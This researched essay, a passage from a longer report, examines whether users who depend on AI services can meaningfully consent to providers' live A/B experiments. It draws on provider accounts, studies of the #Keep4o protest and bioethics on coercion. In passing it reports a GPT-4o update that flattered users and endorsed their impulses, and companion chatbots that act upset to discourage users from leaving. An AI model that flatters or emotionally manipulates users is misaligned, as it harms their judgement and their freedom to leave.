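# Consent to live experiments on people who depend on an AI service

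## What does a live experiment on AI users look like?

A live experiment is a deliberate trial or comparison of how a product behaves, run on people who are using the product for their own purposes. Companies that provide AI assistants, such as OpenAI (ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Microsoft (GitHub Copilot), run live experiments to decide which changes to keep. The usual design is the A/B test, in which the company randomly assigns users to two or more versions and compares the results. Software companies ran A/B tests on buttons and page layouts long before they offered AI assistants, but a change to an AI assistant can also alter the advice a person gets or the code a person ships.

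Doctors and social scientists who study people normally need their informed consent first. A competent person must give this consent voluntarily and understand what the researcher proposes. AI users have normally agreed instead to the provider's terms of service, the standard contract people accept when they open an account. The difference matters little to someone who can switch to a rival, but it matters more to a dependent user, who would bear a serious loss by leaving the service or has no power to leave it. Examples include a clerk whose employer chose the assistant and a lonely person who talks to a chatbot every evening.

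### The parts a provider can change

The deepest change is to a model's weights, the billions of numbers, set in training, that determine how it answers. OpenAI put GPT-4o into ChatGPT in May 2024 and over the next year released five major updates to it focused on personality and helpfulness, according to the company's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The model kept its name throughout.

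Cursor, a company that makes an AI code editor, updates its model much faster. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes how the company serves a version of its Composer model to customers, uses their reactions to retrain it, checks the new version against benchmarks and releases it. The cycle takes about five hours. Someone who works a full day in Cursor may use two different models under the same name, and may have helped train the second.

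Hidden instructions are quicker to alter. Providers put a system prompt, text that users don't normally see, ahead of every conversation, and changing a few words in it can change the manner of every reply. OpenAI changed the system prompt for GPT-5.2 Instant in January 2026 to make the model more conversational, according to its *Model Release Notes*. That April, Anthropic added a line to the system prompt of Claude Code, its programming assistant, because its newest model was wordy. The line limited final replies to 100 words unless the task needed more. Weeks of internal testing had found no problem. As complaints about quality mounted, Anthropic ran a broader set of tests, saw a 3% drop on one of them, and removed the line four days after adding it. Anthropic described these events in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*.

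In routing, which is less familiar, software picks which of several models answers a given message. In autumn 2025 OpenAI was sending messages that showed signs of acute distress to a different model from the one that would otherwise have answered. According to a statement by Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, reproduced in Willison (2025), the switch works message by message, and ChatGPT will name the active model if the user thinks to ask.

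The last example is default settings, such as how long a model "thinks" before it replies. On 4 March 2026 Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default effort from high to medium, because at the high setting some users waited so long that the screen seemed frozen. The company explained the change in a dialog box and then added several reminders that anyone could switch back. Most users stayed on medium anyway. Anthropic restored the higher default on 7 April after complaints. Notice may therefore be a weak remedy, since most people keep a provider's default even when told they can change it.

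These changes matter to users, as OpenAI acknowledges. Its help page *What to expect when models change* warns that even subtle differences may affect workflows and says that a familiar model may have helped someone through stressful moments. It directs readers who are struggling with the loss to crisis support.

### From candidate to release

OpenAI's 2025 account is an unusually plain description of how a new model reaches the public. The company published it after releasing a GPT-4o update that turned out sycophantic, flattering users and endorsing their impulses. A candidate model goes through several kinds of check:

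1. Offline evaluations, which are sets of test questions on mathematics, coding, chat and personality. No users take part.
2. Spot checks by experienced staff, who talk to the model at length and judge whether it feels right. OpenAI's informal name for these is "vibe checks".
3. Safety evaluations, which can block a launch. At the time they dealt mostly with malicious users, though OpenAI also tested answers to high-stakes questions, such as those about suicide or health. For the most capable models, people inside and outside the company also attack the model to find its failures.
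4. A small A/B test on real users. OpenAI compares the versions by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, by which of two answers people prefer, and by patterns of use.

The order of testing counts in favour of live experiments, because the company already believes the candidate is safe and probably better before any member of the public uses it. Patients in early drug trials often have weaker assurance than that. But the company runs this last stage because it isn't sure, and because its own staff and test questions miss things.

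After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI promised that behaviour problems could block a launch even when the A/B results looked good. It also planned to let users opt into an extra alpha phase "in some cases", which suggests that users do not opt into ordinary A/B tests.

### Inside an A/B test

In November 2026, Microsoft's AI and VS Code teams gave a much more detailed account in *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot*. Copilot suggests a programmer's next edit as they type, and Microsoft wanted to replace the three models that did this with one. Before giving any candidate to customers, its engineers sampled models every 100 training steps, screened them on 19 hand-picked cases, tested those that passed on four larger benchmarks, and had colleagues and human raters try the best.

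Before each A/B test, the team wrote down the target metrics it hoped to improve. For the first merged model, these included the delay before a suggestion appears and the amount of text the model has to generate. The team also chose guardrail metrics, which must not get worse, such as how many suggestions people accept, how many they dismiss, and how many accepted characters are still there 30 seconds or five minutes later.

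The team then drew a small random fraction of the eligible people on the stable release of VS Code, the editor in which Copilot runs, and split them equally into groups called arms, one for each version under comparison. The control arm kept the current product and the treatment arm got the candidate. Everything else stayed the same. When each arm has thousands of people, random assignment spreads fast typists and beginners about evenly between them, so a difference in results must come from the change or from chance.

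In practice a computer uses a formula to assign users to the arms of an experiment. *Enabling Creative Exploration for Vibe Design Agents* (2026) describes an experiment on an AI product that generates screen designs, in which software scrambled each user's pseudonymous ID to place them in one of 1,000 buckets. Each arm got 1% of users for four days and 10% after that. The formula has to put a returning user back in the same arm, as *Assign Experiment Variants at Scale in Online Controlled Experiments* (Li, Jamkhande and colleagues, 2022) explains, and it has to make each experiment's assignments independent of every other's. Independence matters because large technology companies run hundreds or thousands of A/B tests at once, each with millions of users, so one customer can easily be in several.

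Most of the Copilot tests lasted at least seven days, which averages out differences between days of the week. Some lasted 14 days, and the shortest lasted five. Users went on working as usual. Afterwards the team compared each metric across the arms and calculated a p-value, the probability of seeing a gap at least that large if the two versions did not really differ. They accepted a candidate only if it achieved its intended gain with no statistically significant loss on a guardrail. Microsoft's engineers warn that failing to detect a loss does not prove that there was none, so they also held back candidates whose results were too uncertain or that colleagues had judged inadequate.

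The first merged model cut the delay by 6.77% and the amount of generated text by 58.93%, without significantly worsening the guardrail metrics. The second, which also completed half-typed lines, reduced dismissed suggestions by 10.06%, but that result was not statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

An early Copilot experiment dropped the separate completion model before its replacement was ready, and users given that version accepted fewer suggestions and kept less of the suggested text. Those developers had a worse tool during the trial. The harm was surely slight, and the team learned what to fix. But some test versions will be worse than the existing product, since a provider that knew in advance which versions would be worse would not need the test. How bad a worse version can be depends on what the tool is for. The Copilot metrics count clicks, characters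 and milliseconds, and a company testing a companion chatbot or a medical assistant with similar measures could miss most of what its users care about.

### Rollouts, preference questions and changes for everyone

To users, a staged rollout looks like an A/B test. The provider releases a change to a growing share of users while watching for problems, so for a while one person has the new version and a colleague doesn't. But in a rollout the provider has already decided to make the change and is checking whether anything breaks, while in an A/B test it is still choosing. The two often overlap, as in the design product's four days at 1%. In April 2026 Anthropic promised more gradual rollouts for any Claude Code change that might make the tool less intelligent, which protects users.

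Sometimes users can tell that something is being tested, because the provider asks them to compare answers. ChatGPT occasionally shows two answers with the question "Which response do you prefer?", and Google does the same in AI Studio, its site for building with its models. In a forum post, *Give users an option to opt out of response selection*, one ChatGPT customer objected to doing unpaid testing and reported deleting the chat whenever the question appears.

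A provider can also change the product for everyone, with no control group. OpenAI did this by accident in January 2026. It meant to shorten the thinking time of two settings in GPT-5.2 Thinking but also shortened a third, Extended, which people choose when they want the model to think longer. OpenAI could not announce this change in advance because it had not intended it. It restored the setting on 4 February, after 25 days.

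These practices are very hard to tell apart from inside a single account. Even Anthropic struggled in the spring of 2026, when three changes to Claude Code reached different groups of users on different schedules and together looked like a vague general decline. One change contained a bug that made the assistant forget its own reasoning. Two unrelated experiments made the bug harder for engineers to reproduce, and finding the cause took them more than a week.

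### The plan-mode test

Claude Code has a "plan mode" in which it outlines what it intends to do, and the programmer approves or rejects the outline before the software changes any code. On 14 March 2026 a complaint about this feature reached Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers. In *Please do not A/B test my workflow*, ramoz (2026) objected that Anthropic was experimenting on a work tool that the author paid $200 a month for.

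ramoz later removed the technical details from the post, so they survive second-hand. The fullest version is in a critical news item, *Anthropic Is Silently A/B Testing Claude Code's Plan Mode on Paying Users*. By that account a developer who was building a tool to display plans found the experiment inside Claude Code's program file. It had four variants with the internal labels null, trim, cut and cap, each stricter than the last. Under "cap" a plan could run to 40 lines at most, with no background section and no paragraphs of prose, and the model had instructions to cut prose before file paths if it ran over. When a user left plan mode, the software logged the length of the plan, whether the user had approved it, and the variant. Users got no notice and had no switch to turn the experiment off.

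The article speculated that Anthropic wanted to see how much it could strip out before people pushed back. But the engineer who ran the test said in the Hacker News thread that it was meant to find out whether shorter plans would make people hit their rate limits less often. Rate limits cap how much a subscriber may use the service in a given period. A few thousand paying users had the 40-line version, and the engineer ended the test early.

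The stated motive is believable and partly in the user's interest, since running out of allowance in the middle of a job is a common annoyance. But it doesn't quite answer the complaint, because people use the plan to check what the software is about to do, and the experiment varied how much there was to check. The logged data couldn't show whether that did any harm. A programmer may approve a short plan quickly because it is clear, or because it leaves out the doubtful step.

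Other programmers were divided. One of the first to answer ramoz thought the talk of silent experimentation was overdone and A/B testing was fine in principle, but objected to making the tool much less effective. Another estimated that a big technology company runs about 10,000 experiments at any one time, many of them as small as the wording of a button. A third, who claimed to work in such companies, reckoned that over 90% of these experiments aim at short-term gain for the firm. These are anonymous estimates and deserve little weight. Another commenter noted, more usefully, that an organisation measuring whether Claude Code helps its staff can no longer trust a bad result, because the staff may have been given a worse version of the tool. The same commenter observed that some firms use language models in hiring, where an undisclosed test would also affect applicants who never signed up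 for anything.

The terms ramoz had agreed to depend on the type of account. Anthropic's *Data usage* places individual Claude Code subscribers under its consumer terms, and team and enterprise accounts under its commercial terms. The page lists switches for telemetry, error reports and satisfaction surveys, but doesn't offer any of them as a way to opt out of experiments. Individuals accept the contract themselves, while in a company the employer usually accepts it. Experiments reach company accounts too. On Hacker News, bcherny, a member of the Claude Code team, announced a plan to test a higher default effort on Teams and Enterprise users. Most of them would probably have liked the change, though it would have increased response time and usage, and they could reverse it in the settings.

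A subscriber who accepts terms in January cannot have understood an experiment that an engineer thinks up in March, so accepting the terms is not informed consent. A dependent user's agreement also may not be voluntary, because refusing means losing the tool, and philosophers disagree about when that kind of pressure invalidates consent. Can people who cannot easily leave an AI service give meaningful consent to experiments on them, and if they can't, who should have the power to approve, limit and stop those experiments?

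## Which users cannot readily leave, and what holds them?

Someone who dislikes a change to an AI assistant can often switch to a rival. People who can't switch have different reasons, and different parties could help them. An employer or university may have chosen the system. A person's prompts, habits and records may work properly in only one product. The alternatives may cost too much or do the job worse. The person may also be attached to a particular model or rely on it when distressed. Some of the best evidence concerns people who gave up AI altogether, which is a bigger step than leaving one provider.

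### When someone else chose the system

The clearest figures come from universities. In May 2026 California State University renewed its contract for ChatGPT Edu, the version OpenAI sells to universities, at $13 million a year for three years. The contract serves more than 470,000 students and 63,000 faculty and staff, according to Local News Matters (2026), which called it OpenAI's largest partnership in higher education. The University of Maine system signed a two-year contract the same month (Turman, *UMaine goes all in on AI amid upcoming layoffs and tech fears*, 2026). In November the University of California signed a systemwide agreement at $1.2 million a year (Daily Bruin, *UC signs deal with OpenAI to expand AI access, lower costs*, 2026). It has over 300,000 students and 265,000 faculty and staff, according to *University of California Gives 300,000 Students Free ChatGPT and Codex*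 (Faisal, 2026).

These are counts of people with access, who don't necessarily depend on the service. Only about 47% of Cal State's staff and students had activated their accounts by September 2026 (Torres, 2026, *CSU system renews $39M OpenAI contract*). Access turns into dependence when the institution requires the tool, or sets a pace of work that nobody can keep up without it. A student can ignore ChatGPT Edu if the lecturer accepts work done with any assistant or none, but may have to drop the course to avoid it if the assignments are built inside it. Leaving is harder for employees, who can be fired for putting customer records into an assistant the company hasn't approved. The university figures don't show how many people are in that position.

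The institution is best placed to remove this barrier, by accepting another tool for the same task or by cancelling. Cal State can cancel each year with advance notice, according to LAist's *CSU renews contract with OpenAI, meaning three more years of ChatGPT*. An individual student can only protest. Hyson (2026) reported in *SDSU students call on university system to cancel contract with OpenAI* that students at San Diego State, one of the system's campuses, called in October 2026 for the system to end the contract. But the university's AI advisory committee had unanimously recommended renewal. At the University of California, faculty leaders asked for a delay, and the administration signed anyway.

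Price also discourages Cal State from leaving. Its new contract allows up to 675,000 users, which works out at about $19 a year each. Its spokesperson told LAist that every other vendor had quoted substantially more.

### Work built around one product

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o for most users. People protested under the hashtag #Keep4o, and within days OpenAI restored the old model as an option. It retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026 with about two weeks' notice. This is the best-documented case of users losing a model they relied on.

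In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) collected all 1,482 public English-language posts on X with the hashtag #Keep4o from 6 to 14 August 2025. Two researchers read every post and marked which of ten themes it showed. About 13% of the posts (192) showed what Lai calls instrumental dependency. Their writers had learned the model's quirks, worked out elaborate prompts and built routines around its output. One creative professional described losing it without notice as a huge blow to business.

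The 13% is a share of the posts Lai found by searching for the protest's own hashtag, not a share of ChatGPT's users. People who liked GPT-5, didn't care, or quietly moved to a rival mostly never entered the sample. The posts came from only 381 accounts, nearly four each, so someone who wrote all week counts for more than someone who wrote once. People also write for an audience on X and may exaggerate, as Lai acknowledges. Lai also defines instrumental dependency broadly, including a boost to self-esteem and even one-sided emotional bonds alongside productivity.

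Such users stand to lose mostly time, because they need weeks to learn how another model behaves and make mistakes meanwhile. How much time depends partly on the provider. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, cites older research on online brokers in which switching costs varied considerably between firms. Wu also cites an argument that customers who can't take their data with them lose bargaining power when a service changes. To make leaving easier, a provider can let people export their conversations, users can keep their prompts in their own files, and an employer can avoid building on features that only one vendor offers.

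Exporting is of limited help because a prompt tuned to one model may work badly on another. For the same reason, people who stay with a service can lose their working methods when its model changes. In August 2025, OpenAI's customers kept their accounts and chat histories, but some found that their methods no longer worked.

### No substitute as good or as cheap

Wu studied the same movement over a longer period and in 38 languages, collecting 61,846 original posts from 6,270 accounts between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the 22,879 posts that gave an explicit reason for keeping GPT-4o, 28% argued that nothing else was equivalent. Wu's sample has the same bias as Lai's because it also consists of posts with the protest's hashtag. GPT-4o mini, a smaller relative of the disputed model, sorted the posts into categories. In an early check of 200 posts, a human coder agreed well with the majority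 result from five models on which posts argued that nothing else was equivalent, but the checks are unfinished.

Only 2.3% of the posts that Wu could classify were mainly about finding an alternative. Wu takes this to mean that users doubted a replacement was possible. It may also mean that those who found a decent alternative stopped posting.

For programmers, the alternative to an AI service is sometimes working by hand. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, pays experienced open-source developers to do tasks randomly assigned to be done with or without AI (METR, 2026). When it started a new round in August 2025, more of the developers it approached than before said they would not want to do half their work without AI, even at $50 an hour for tasks of their own choosing. METR still gathered data on 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Between 30% and 50%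 of those surveyed said they were holding back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One participant completed none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. Another compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to Uber.

METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour, which must explain some of the reluctance, and it thinks the problem affects a minority of developers and tasks. The reluctance also doesn't show how much developers would lose without AI. In METR's first experiment, in early 2025, developers took 19% longer when they were allowed to use AI. In the later round, returning developers were an estimated 18% faster with it, with a plausible range from 38% faster to 9% slower. METR suspects that the true gain is larger, because the people and tasks with the most to gain were missing from the experiment.

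These developers didn't want to give up AI, but many of them could presumably switch from Claude Code to a rival within a day or two. However, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft all test changes on their users, so a developer who switches between them is still subject to experiments, run by a different company.

Cost is a greater barrier to leaving for people with less money. Cal State students may keep ChatGPT Edu for up to a year after they graduate, and then they must pay, find something free or do without. Competition lowers this barrier when rivals improve their products or cut their prices. Some #Keep4o users went further and asked OpenAI to release the model's weights so that they could run it themselves.

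### Attachment and distress

About 27% of Lai's posts (402) expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and 6.3% (93) expressed both attachment and instrumental dependency. The same limits apply to these shares, and other samples of the same event gave different ones. Naito (2025), in *The GPT-4o Shock*, gathered 150 posts, mostly from X, in the first 48 hours and found attachment in 78% of the Japanese posts and 38% of the English ones. In Wu's larger collection, about 15% of the posts that could be classified gave trust or an ongoing relationship as a reason for keeping the model. The researchers defined attachment differently and sampled different weeks and languages, so none of these figures is a baseline for the others or for ChatGPT's users in general.

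The posts are better evidence of why a rival product doesn't help. "Without the 4o, he's not Rui," one user wrote of a companion. Lai found few stories of people moving to another service, and explains this with the economist Albert Hirschman's distinction between exit (leaving) and voice (complaining in the hope of change). If the companion exists only inside one company's model, users can only complain. They can also face more than one barrier. One person mourned a companion called Solace and added, "I am stuck on a teams account and have no access to 4o."

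Younger users describe similar ties to companion chatbots. In *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026) narrowed 895,600 posts from 260 Reddit communities to 3,930 that seemed relevant to teenagers. Of these, 584 touched on how updates, subscriptions, outages or data practices affected a relationship with a chatbot. One writer reported a panic attack on waking to find the site down. Another kept renewing a paid plan because losing access felt unbearable. Some copied old conversations into new accounts, and one person said a character rebuilt on another service wouldn't feel like the same companion.

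These accounts show what can happen but are weak evidence of how often it happens. The researchers searched for words associated with attachment, distress and overuse, so troubled users were bound to be over-represented. They used a language model to infer from each text whether its author was 13 to 17, and did not verify any ages. The quotations are paraphrased to protect the writers.

Users who leave can lose a source of comfort, and some grieve for it. Letting them take their data with them eases the loss only slightly. Notice and a period of overlap between models would probably help more, as would a promise to keep the old model available, if the provider keeps that promise. Friends, family and health services can help in a way the provider can't, by being there when the chatbot isn't. Providers could also stop making it harder to leave. Users described characters that act upset when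 someone says goodbye, and one felt guilty towards a chatbot, despite knowing it wasn't real, for pursuing someone at school.

### What happens when people do stop

Many regular users can stop, at least for a while. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) recruited 625 people in the United States who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day. They randomly assigned 306 to give up AI assistants for fourteen days and the other 319 to do so for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 assistants. Participants earned $22.25 for completing all the surveys. Those who stayed off AI for their full assigned period also earned $40 a week, or $80 for fourteen days and $5.71 for one day.

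In the two-week group, 263 people (85.9%) completed the final survey, and 214 of them (81%) had avoided AI throughout. In the one-day group, only 237 (74.3%) completed it, and 217 of them (92%) had complied. The two-week group probably had fewer dropouts, despite giving up more, because its members stood to receive $80. If dropouts count as failures, about 70% of those asked to stop for two weeks did so, as far as the researchers could tell. The researchers could see ChatGPT messages sent from any device, but they would know that someone had used a different assistant on a phone only if that person admitted it.

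Stopping seems to have done them little harm. The time they spent working didn't change significantly. Their loneliness fell slightly compared with the one-day group, by about a tenth of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely scores are spread), and the difference was still there two weeks after the experiment.

Zhao and colleagues enrolled only people willing to stop using AI for $40 a week. Freelancers whose income depends on the tool would probably have refused, as would people who use a chatbot to get through panic attacks. Participants also knew when they would get their assistants back, and could put off tasks that needed one. The experiment is therefore good evidence that many regular users can manage a paid fortnight without AI, but weak evidence about leaving for good. *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (2026) reports a much smaller diary study in which knowledge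 workers were asked to go without language models for four working days. It excludes one participant who didn't keep to the rules and analyses the other ten.

Some users of companion chatbots also quit. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) describes a survey of 1,182 active users of Character.AI, a companion chatbot service. About a year later, 439 of them answered a follow-up survey, and 108 of those (a quarter) no longer used chatbots at all. The other 63% of the original sample did not reply. People who have quit seem more likely to ignore a survey about chatbots, so the true share who quit may well be higher.

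Switching is easier than stopping. Many people keep two or three assistants and move between them when one gives a poor answer, which is presumably why Zhao and colleagues had to block 36 services and not just ChatGPT. Even one of the #Keep4o posts reads, "Maybe it's time I get used to Gemini." None of these studies counted the people who switch, and samples drawn from protest hashtags and companion forums leave most of them out by design. They may well be the majority, in which case a rule that treated every user as trapped would be wrong about most users.

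### Telling degrees of dependence apart

A useful scale starts from what would happen if a person left this week.

| Degree | If the person left this week | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Free | They would do the same things elsewhere within a day | Someone who already uses two assistants |
| Inconvenienced | They would lose some days or weeks to rebuilding, and little after that | A programmer with carefully tuned prompts |
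| Dependent | They would suffer a lasting loss of income, grades or support, or they cannot leave without someone else's permission | A clerk whose employer chose the assistant |
| Acutely dependent | They could come to serious harm within hours | Someone who relies on a chatbot during panic attacks |

Only the last two rows fit the definition of a dependent user. But the second row matters for live experiments because switching services can take longer than the test. Microsoft's Copilot tests mostly ran for one or two weeks, and a programmer who needs three weeks to move elsewhere can't leave before a two-week test ends, even if they know about it. The same person can also fall in different rows for different uses, such as being free to leave when looking up recipes but dependent when writing reports for an employer.

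Hours of use are a poor guide to which row someone belongs in, because many heavy users could easily change products. In Zhao and colleagues' study, daily time spent with AI made no difference to how much loneliness fell during the break, but people who had held an account for longer benefited more. That result concerns loneliness and not dependence, but it suggests that daily use doesn't capture how much AI has become part of someone's life. Asking how much money a person would want in return for stopping is more direct, though someone short of cash may accept $40 even if they would lose a great deal by stopping. Naito suggests watching for people who keep returning to a model after its provider has announced its retirement, and running opt-in surveys about how much they would miss it.

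A provider can easily find some dependent users, because it knows which accounts belong to an employer or a university and can ask the institution whether it requires people to use the tool. Someone who opens a chatbot only on very bad nights is much harder to identify, because in the usage logs they may look like someone who hardly needs it.

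## Does consent count when a person depends on whoever asks for it?

A provider that can't tell which users depend on it could ask everyone for consent before a test. The clerk whose employer chose the assistant would see the same question as a hobbyist with three rival chatbots, and both might click yes, but their answers may not be equally valid as consent. Philosophers have long argued about similar cases, mostly involving patients, research subjects, workers and citizens, and much of that argument applies here.

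### What a valid yes requires

Writers on informed consent mostly agree on five elements: disclosure of the relevant facts, understanding, voluntariness, competence to decide, and consent itself. In *The Concepts of Informed Consent and Competence*, Faden and Beauchamp (1986) think this list works better as a basis for hospital rules than as a definition. A doctor about to have a familiar operation, for example, could give well-informed consent with no disclosure at all. On their account, a person gives informed consent when they intentionally authorise a professional to go ahead, with substantial understanding and substantially free of control by others.

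Someone who authorises a procedure does more than go along with it. They use their own authority to give another person the right to act, and take on some responsibility for what follows. Faden and Beauchamp imagine a patient, John, who yields to a doctor's orders the way a child submits to a spanking from the school principal. John has assented to the orders but hasn't authorised them. A user who clicks "Continue" to get rid of a dialog box is closer to assenting than to authorising.

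Institutions also use "informed consent" in a looser sense, for any agreement that satisfies their rules. In one of Faden and Beauchamp's examples, a nineteen-year-old thinks hard and decides to give a kidney to her twin. She has authorised the operation, but her consent isn't legally valid because her state sets the age of consent to surgery at 21. Conversely, a North Carolina statute they discuss made a signed form valid if a reasonable person would have understood it, even if the actual patient had not. Accepting terms of service usually resembles the North Carolina case.

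Competence is the ability to do a particular task, so it varies with the task and the time. A person who relies on a chatbot during panic attacks may be able to decide about a test on a calm afternoon but not during an attack. *Vulnerability in Research Subjects*, by the philosopher Kipnis, describes women who arrived at a hospital miscarrying and had to decide about a complex drug trial with no time to learn what it involved. A provider that asks for consent on the first screen a distressed user sees makes the same mistake of asking at a bad time.

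### Join the test or lose the account

Voluntariness is the most difficult element for dependent users. Suppose the clerk processes insurance claims and must use an assistant that summarises customers' files. The provider wants to test a version that writes shorter summaries, and could ask in three ways:

- Join the test or lose your account.
- Join the test and get a better plan free.
- Join the test or keep the version you have.

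On a widely shared analysis, whether the threat to close the account is coercive depends on what the clerk has a right to. The bioethicists Alan Wertheimer and Franklin Miller hold that a proposal coerces someone, in a way that invalidates consent, only if the proposer threatens to violate that person's rights or neglect an obligation to them, and the person has no reasonable alternative to accepting. *How Payment for Research Participation Can Be Coercive* (Millum and Garnett, 2019) illustrates this with a robber and a surgeon. The robber who demands "Your money or your life!" threatens to violate the victim's rights, so handing over the wallet isn't valid consent. The surgeon who tells a patient with appendicitis to have an operation or probably die makes no threat, so the patient's consent is valid even though refusing would be just as deadly.

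If the clerk's employer has paid for the year, closing the account would break an obligation. The provider owes that obligation to the employer, who signed the contract, so Wertheimer and Miller's test fits more neatly when the user is also the customer. If the contract lets the provider close any account whenever it likes, the threat may violate no right at all. This is a weakness in applying the test to software, because the provider writes the contract. It could reserve the right to change or withdraw everything, and then none of its demands would count as a threat. But the test covers moral rights as well as contractual ones, and a company that has encouraged people to build their working day around a product plausibly owes them some notice, whatever the contract says. Deciding whether the provider is coercing anyone then requires first deciding what it owes its users.

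In *Are Markets Coercive?*, the blogger bleedingheartlibertarian makes a related objection to libertarians who define voluntary exchange as non-coercive. The blogger thinks this definition makes the concept of coercion useless for criticising anything. The blogger instead treats coercion as a matter of fact and then asks how serious it is, given how much the lost options matter, what other options remain and how directly someone compels the choice. By those standards, the coercion in the clerk's case is serious, because the clerk's job is at stake, the employer allows no other tool, and the provider can close the account at once.

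The political philosopher Serena Olsaretti bases her account of voluntary choice on the person's reasons rather than on anyone's rights. In *Liberty, Desert and the Market* (2004), she argues that a choice is non-voluntary if the person makes it because there is no acceptable alternative, judged by an objective standard such as well-being. A choice can be non-voluntary even if nobody coerces the person. *The Concept of Voluntariness* (Colburn, 2008) retells two of her examples. Daisy lives in a city surrounded by desert and wants to leave, but stays because the journey would kill her. She is free to go because nobody prevents her, but she doesn't stay voluntarily. Wendy lives inside an impenetrable fence and couldn't leave, but she stays voluntarily because she likes it there.

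Colburn adds that an alternative is unacceptable in the relevant sense only if it would do the person serious harm, more than anyone could reasonably expect them to bear. So a clerk who joins the test only because they would lose their job by refusing does not join voluntarily, whatever the wording of the contract. A hobbyist who gets the same offer in the same words, but would lose only an afternoon moving to a rival service, does join voluntarily.

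One objection to Olsaretti's definition is that a patient with appendicitis also chooses surgery because the alternative is unacceptable, yet nobody thinks the surgeon should therefore refuse to operate. Olsaretti disagrees with Wertheimer and Miller largely because they are answering different questions. Wertheimer and Miller ask whether consent gives the other party permission to act. Olsaretti (2008), in *The Concept of Voluntariness – A Reply*, asks whether people can fairly be left to bear the results of their choices. Both questions matter in a live experiment. Suppose the clerk agrees under pressure, a shortened summary omits the one sentence that mattered, and a customer loses a valid claim. Even if the agreement made the test permissible, the provider can't fairly use it to dismiss the clerk's complaint.

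Millum and Garnett also distinguish two kinds of coercion. They accept Wertheimer and Miller's account of the kind that invalidates consent, and describe another, coercion as subjection, which is a loss of freedom. It occurs when a person acts because it is the only way to avoid something they find unacceptably bad, someone else has helped to make it the only way, and that someone is not acting purely for reasons the person shares. The join-or-lose offer meets all three conditions, since the provider created the choice and wants data or lower running costs, while the clerk wants to keep a job. A security fix that the provider forced on everyone purely to protect them would not meet the third. In Millum and Garnett's view, subjection doesn't cancel consent, but it is a harm to the person and should be counted as one when anyone weighs up a study.

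Kipnis would ask whether the bargain is fair. A patient with a dangerous infection must take the antibiotic or die, and still owes the doctor a normal fee. If the doctor demands an exorbitant fee, the patient can fairly complain of exploitation. The patient has the same number of choices in both cases, and only the fairness of the deal differs. Someone who gets an assistant for free in return for occasional harmless tests may have a fair deal even if they can't afford another assistant. The clerk who must join or lose the account gets only continued use of something the employer already pays for. That offer fails Kipnis's test as well as Olsaretti's. It also fails Wertheimer and Miller's if the user had a claim to keep the account, as most people who have paid will.

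### Join the test and get a better plan free

Members of research ethics committees often think that paying participants is coercive. In a survey cited by Millum and Garnett, some 65% of committee members, researchers and others involved in studies of people said it would be coercion if payment led people to take part who otherwise would not. By that standard, nearly every wage is coercive. Wertheimer and Miller (2008), in *Payment for research participation*, reply that an offer of a benefit can't coerce anyone, although it may unduly induce them. The Belmont Report, a founding document of US research ethics, describes undue influence as the use of an "excessive, unwarranted, inappropriate, or improper reward" or similar overture to gain compliance.

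Slides from the NIH, the US government's medical research agency, offer a way to judge whether payment is "excessive". They present a position that Wertheimer and Miller developed with two colleagues, that payment is a problem for consent only when it distorts how people see the risks and benefits, and that reviewers should hesitate to assume a distortion without evidence. Colburn's threshold supports the same conclusion. An option doesn't become unacceptable just because another is so attractive that turning it down would be irrational, so a clerk who joins an experiment to get a free upgrade has joined voluntarily.

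An upgrade offered as a reward is worth little to a clerk whose employer pays for the service. To a freelancer, it could replace a $200 monthly subscription like the one ramoz had, saving $2,400 over a year, and someone who badly wants that saving may skim the description of the risks. The size of the reward doesn't show whether this has happened, but a provider could find out by asking a sample of volunteers what they think the risks are and comparing the answers of those who were short of money with the rest.

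Poverty raises a separate problem, closer to Kipnis's concern with fairness. Someone who needs the better plan to cope with official letters, and can't pay for it, may understand the risks perfectly and accept because they have no other way to get it. If the test is safe, forbidding the offer would only leave this person worse off. If the test is risky, the provider is putting the risk on people too poor to refuse. Kipnis suggests applying the standards that society already applies to comparable paid activities, including compensation for people who get hurt.

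A free plan can also create the dependence that makes later consent doubtful. Kipnis points out that an early cancer trial can end while some patients are improving, with no promise that they will keep getting the drug. A person who rebuilds their work around a free three-month plan faces a similar but smaller loss when it ends. Their initial consent may be valid, but a request to extend the test "or go back to the basic plan" is harder to refuse.

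### Join the test or keep the version you have

If the clerk can refuse and carry on exactly as before, the consent is valid on all of these accounts. The provider threatens nothing, the alternative is acceptable, and the clerk gives up nothing by refusing. Yet the clerk is still dependent, unable to choose another assistant or stop using this one. Dependence on whoever asks doesn't invalidate consent by itself. It matters because a dependent person can lose a lot by refusing, and it may not matter much when refusing has little effect on them.

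The bioethicist Florencia Luna's work helps to explain why. Luna objects to treating vulnerability as a fixed label for a group. In an example reported in *Vulnerability in the Context of Migration*, a woman isn't vulnerable simply because she is a woman, but becomes so in a country that restricts her reproductive rights, and more so if she is also poor and illiterate. Luna calls each of these sources of vulnerability a layer. *Identifying and evaluating layers of vulnerability* (Luna, 2019) describes layers as dispositions that do harm only when some condition triggers them, and warns that one layer can trigger others in a cascade. For the clerk, the employer's choice of software is one layer and having no savings is another. A threat to close the account would trigger the first, leading to missed targets, a lost job and then unpaid rent. The offer to keep the present version doesn't trigger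 any of the layers, though they all remain.

Kipnis proposes a checklist of six types of vulnerability, while Luna doubts that such taxonomies are useful in practice. But both reject rules that protect people simply by listing groups, and that seems right for AI users. A ban on testing anyone with an employer's account would keep the clerk out of even a harmless test they wanted to join. Exclusion can do much more harm than that. When researchers were first testing antiretroviral drugs for HIV, protective rules kept prisoners out of the trials, and Kipnis recounts that the prisoners complained they were losing their only chance of treatment.

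### Three ways the easy case can fail

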